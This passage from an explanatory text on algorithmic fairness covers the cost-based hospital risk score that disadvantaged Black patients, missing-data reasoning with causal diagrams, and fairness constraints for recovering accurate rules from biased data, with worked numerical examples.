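| Next year's costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's costs in the top 5 percent | $35,541 | $34,059 |

A developer who compared the scores with actual costs would have found almost no difference between the groups. They would have seen the bias only by comparing the scores with illness. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

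Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Hospitals spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but other barriers remained, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The study did not measure how much each barrier contributed to the cost gap.

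The count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness to the cost figures, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients had fewer ordinary outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results provide a second source of evidence, but only for patients who had the tests.

### Changing the target

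The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same inputs, again without race, varying only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
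| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Since everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that predicting cost caused much of the bias. The model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

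The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the gap, but none of the trained models produced a change that large.

Doctors corrected little of the bias when they reviewed the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the program, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

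The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The new target probably overlapped with the measure of success, since both concerned patients' health. None of these experiments tracked whether the program helped the newly selected patients.

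### What happened to the software

The study did not name the algorithm's developer, but Senator Wyden (2024), in a statement to a Senate committee, identified it as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using its product Impact Pro unless it could show that the product did not discriminate, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model predicted costs well, as intended, which was true but did not answer the objection that cost was the wrong target.

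Ziad Obermeyer told the same committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. His written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), added that many developers still describe predictions of cost as predictions of health needs or risks. He proposed that public insurance programs pay only for software whose developers disclose exactly what it predicts, and that the software be tested on independent data. He co-founded a company that offers such tests.

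*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that can help developers compare targets. It identified the least biased of the three targets using records from only 1,024 patients, but it can compare only targets already in the data.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects a score. Adding information can make a score worse when the target is biased. For example, the distance to the nearest clinic might help a model predict who will spend little, because people who live far away get less care. Including it would then improve the cost predictions while lowering the scores of ill people in remote places.

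### Diagrams of how records arise

The researchers could choose a better target because they knew how medical costs arise. Drawn as a causal diagram, that knowledge looks like this:

illness → care received → cost

access to care → care received

Low medical costs can result from good health or from poor access to care, so a model trained on cost cannot distinguish a healthy patient from an ill one who gets little care. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that several causal diagrams can fit the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. For example, they could send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group.

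Diagrams can also show why data is missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a school that records every student's age and gender but lacks some students' weights, so it does not know whether those students are obese.

| Why weights are missing | Arrow in the diagram | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Students lose their questionnaires by accident | None | Missing completely at random |
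| Older students are less willing to report their weight | Age → missing | Missing at random |
| Obese students are embarrassed to report it | Obesity → missing | Missing not at random |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps in this example depend on age. The term still applies because they depend only on age, which the school has recorded for everyone.

Suppose 20 of 100 younger students and 40 of 100 older students are obese. All the younger students report their weight, but only half of the older ones do, whether or not they are obese. The school then has 150 reports, 40 of them from obese students, which suggests a rate of 27 percent. Calculating the rate separately for each age group and weighting it by the group's size gives the correct answer:

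0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

This method fails if obese students withhold their weight because they are obese, since the reports then understate obesity within each age group. Mohan and Pearl prove that no method can then recover the full pattern of age, gender and obesity from this data alone, however many students take part. Researchers also cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. When at least two variables have missing values, a statistical test can sometimes rule out "missing at random", but no test can confirm it.

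Extra information sometimes solves the problem. Suppose people with high incomes often refuse to report them, but an analyst knows everyone's work experience. Among those who report their income, 60 percent of high earners and 20 percent of low earners have long experience. If 44 percent of the whole population has long experience, the true share of high earners, h, must satisfy

0.6h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.44

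so h is 60 percent, even if high earners made up far less of the reported incomes. The calculation assumes that experience affects reporting only through income. Another remedy is to track down a random sample of the people who did not answer.

*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies the same approach to fairness methods, many of which assume complete training data. The researchers used it to design a method for multi-stage decisions that relies only on quantities an analyst can recover from incomplete data. They caution that the method's accuracy and fairness may be unpredictable if the diagram is wrong.

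### Two groups with unequal records

Medical records can miss ill people more often in one group than in another. Suppose two groups of 500 people each include 100 who are ill, but the records capture 90 of them in the first group and only 45 in the second. The last column of the table shows a different scenario that would produce the same records for the second group.

| | First group | Second group, equally ill | Second group, healthier |
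|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of ill people in the records | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Recorded as ill | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 9% | 9% |

If the capture rates are known, and the records never list a healthy person as ill, the correction is simple:

true rate = recorded rate ÷ capture rate

Dividing each group's recorded rate by its capture rate gives an illness rate of 20 percent for both (18 ÷ 0.9 and 9 ÷ 0.45). Without the capture rates, a model trained on the records learns that the second group is half as likely to be ill. More records of the same kind would not help, because less illness and less complete recording would both still produce 9 percent. Web text has a similar problem, because when a crawl contains few reports from a region, we can't tell from the crawl whether little happened there or local publishers blocked the crawler.

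Using the wrong capture rate can also create a bias. If the second group really is healthier, dividing its recorded rate by 0.45 gives 20 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. To find the right capture rate, researchers need evidence from outside the records, such as medical tests on a random sample from each group.

With the correction, a missing diagnosis implies a different chance of illness in each group. If the groups are equally ill, someone with no recorded illness has a 2.4 percent chance of being ill in the first group (10 of 410 people) and a 12.1 percent chance in the second (55 of 455). A score that ignores group membership would treat these people alike. The correction does not identify which people in the second group are the 55 whose illness the records missed.

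A similar difference affects scores that use family history of disease. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied data that under-reported family history more often for Black participants than for white ones. A model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race made the predictions more accurate for them and raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. This is the opposite of what critics have worried about, which is that such adjustments could move Black patients into lower risk categories and reduce their access to screening. The researchers note that other statistical effects may have contributed to the result.

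### Recovering the best rule from biased data

A developer who does not know the capture rates could instead assume that the two groups are alike in certain ways. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness constraint can then lead to the most accurate rule despite biased training data.

Suppose a company wants to select qualified applicants from 800 people in group A and 400 in group B. The best possible rule selects half of each group; 70 percent of the people it selects are qualified, as are 30 percent of those it rejects. The training data is accurate for group A but is missing a random 70 percent of the qualified people in group B.

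The best rule selects 200 people in group B, 140 qualified and 60 unqualified. Only 42 of the qualified people remain in the data. Rejecting everyone the rule selects therefore appears to cause 42 mistakes, while selecting them appears to cause 60, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in group B.

The constraint, called equal opportunity, requires a rule to select the same share of qualified people in both groups. A rule that rejects everyone in group B must therefore also reject everyone in group A, including 280 qualified people the best rule would select. The table counts apparent mistakes only among the people the best rule selects, because the two rules agree on everyone else.

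| Unqualified share of those selected | Mistakes by the best rule | Mistakes by rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 + 60 = 180 | 280 + 42 = 322 |
| 45% | 180 + 90 = 270 | 220 + 33 = 253 |

In the first row, the best rule wins and training recovers it. In the second, qualifications are so hard to predict that rejecting everyone appears better, and the constraint fails. When data is missing in this way, the best rule wins if

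(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and β is the share of group B's qualified people who remain in the data. The left side is 0.24 in the first row and −0.03 in the second. A large, accurately recorded group A makes recovery easier.

Blum and Stangl also considered data that mislabels some of group B's qualified people as unqualified, and data with both problems. They compared equal opportunity with three other methods.

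| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under conditions like the one above | Yes, under similar conditions | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Equalized odds, which also requires equal rates of wrongly selecting unqualified people | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Reweighting group B's data to match group A's share of qualified people | Yes | Yes | No |
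| Demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group | No | No | No |

Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose 60 of 240 people in group B are qualified, or 25 percent, the same share as in group A. If the data omits 120 of the 180 unqualified people in group B and labels 30 of the qualified ones as unqualified, it shows 30 qualified people out of 120. That is still 25 percent, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people in group B have the wrong label.

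### When the groups differ

The proof assumes that the best rule selects the same share of both groups, and that its errors are equally common in both groups and spread evenly across people. It also assumes that the bias affects all qualified people in group B equally, and that the developer has unlimited data.

The assumption that the groups are equal plays the same role as capture rates in the medical example, and it can be wrong. Suppose the best rule still selects half of group A but only a quarter of group B, with the same 30 percent error rate. It then finds 70 percent of the qualified people in group A and about 44 percent in group B. This violates equal opportunity, so the constraint rules out the best rule even if the data has no bias. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as crimes that different groups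 commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group much more often.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these assumptions. They show that the result still holds when the error rate varies from person to person, provided the rate stays below a limit and the two groups have equal shares of qualified people. They also extend the result to any kind of data, but only if the best available rule satisfies the fairness constraint on unbiased data and is robust enough. A developer with only biased data still has to assume that the rule meets these two conditions.

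*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tested Blum and Stangl's result on simulated data. Approaching the theoretical result often took a prohibitive amount of data, and the result failed completely when the researchers relaxed some assumptions. They also tested another fairness method, which removes correlations between group membership and the other inputs. As they removed more of one group's examples from the training data, the method appeared to improve the model's accuracy when they measured it on the biased data, but accuracy on unbiased data did not improve significantly.
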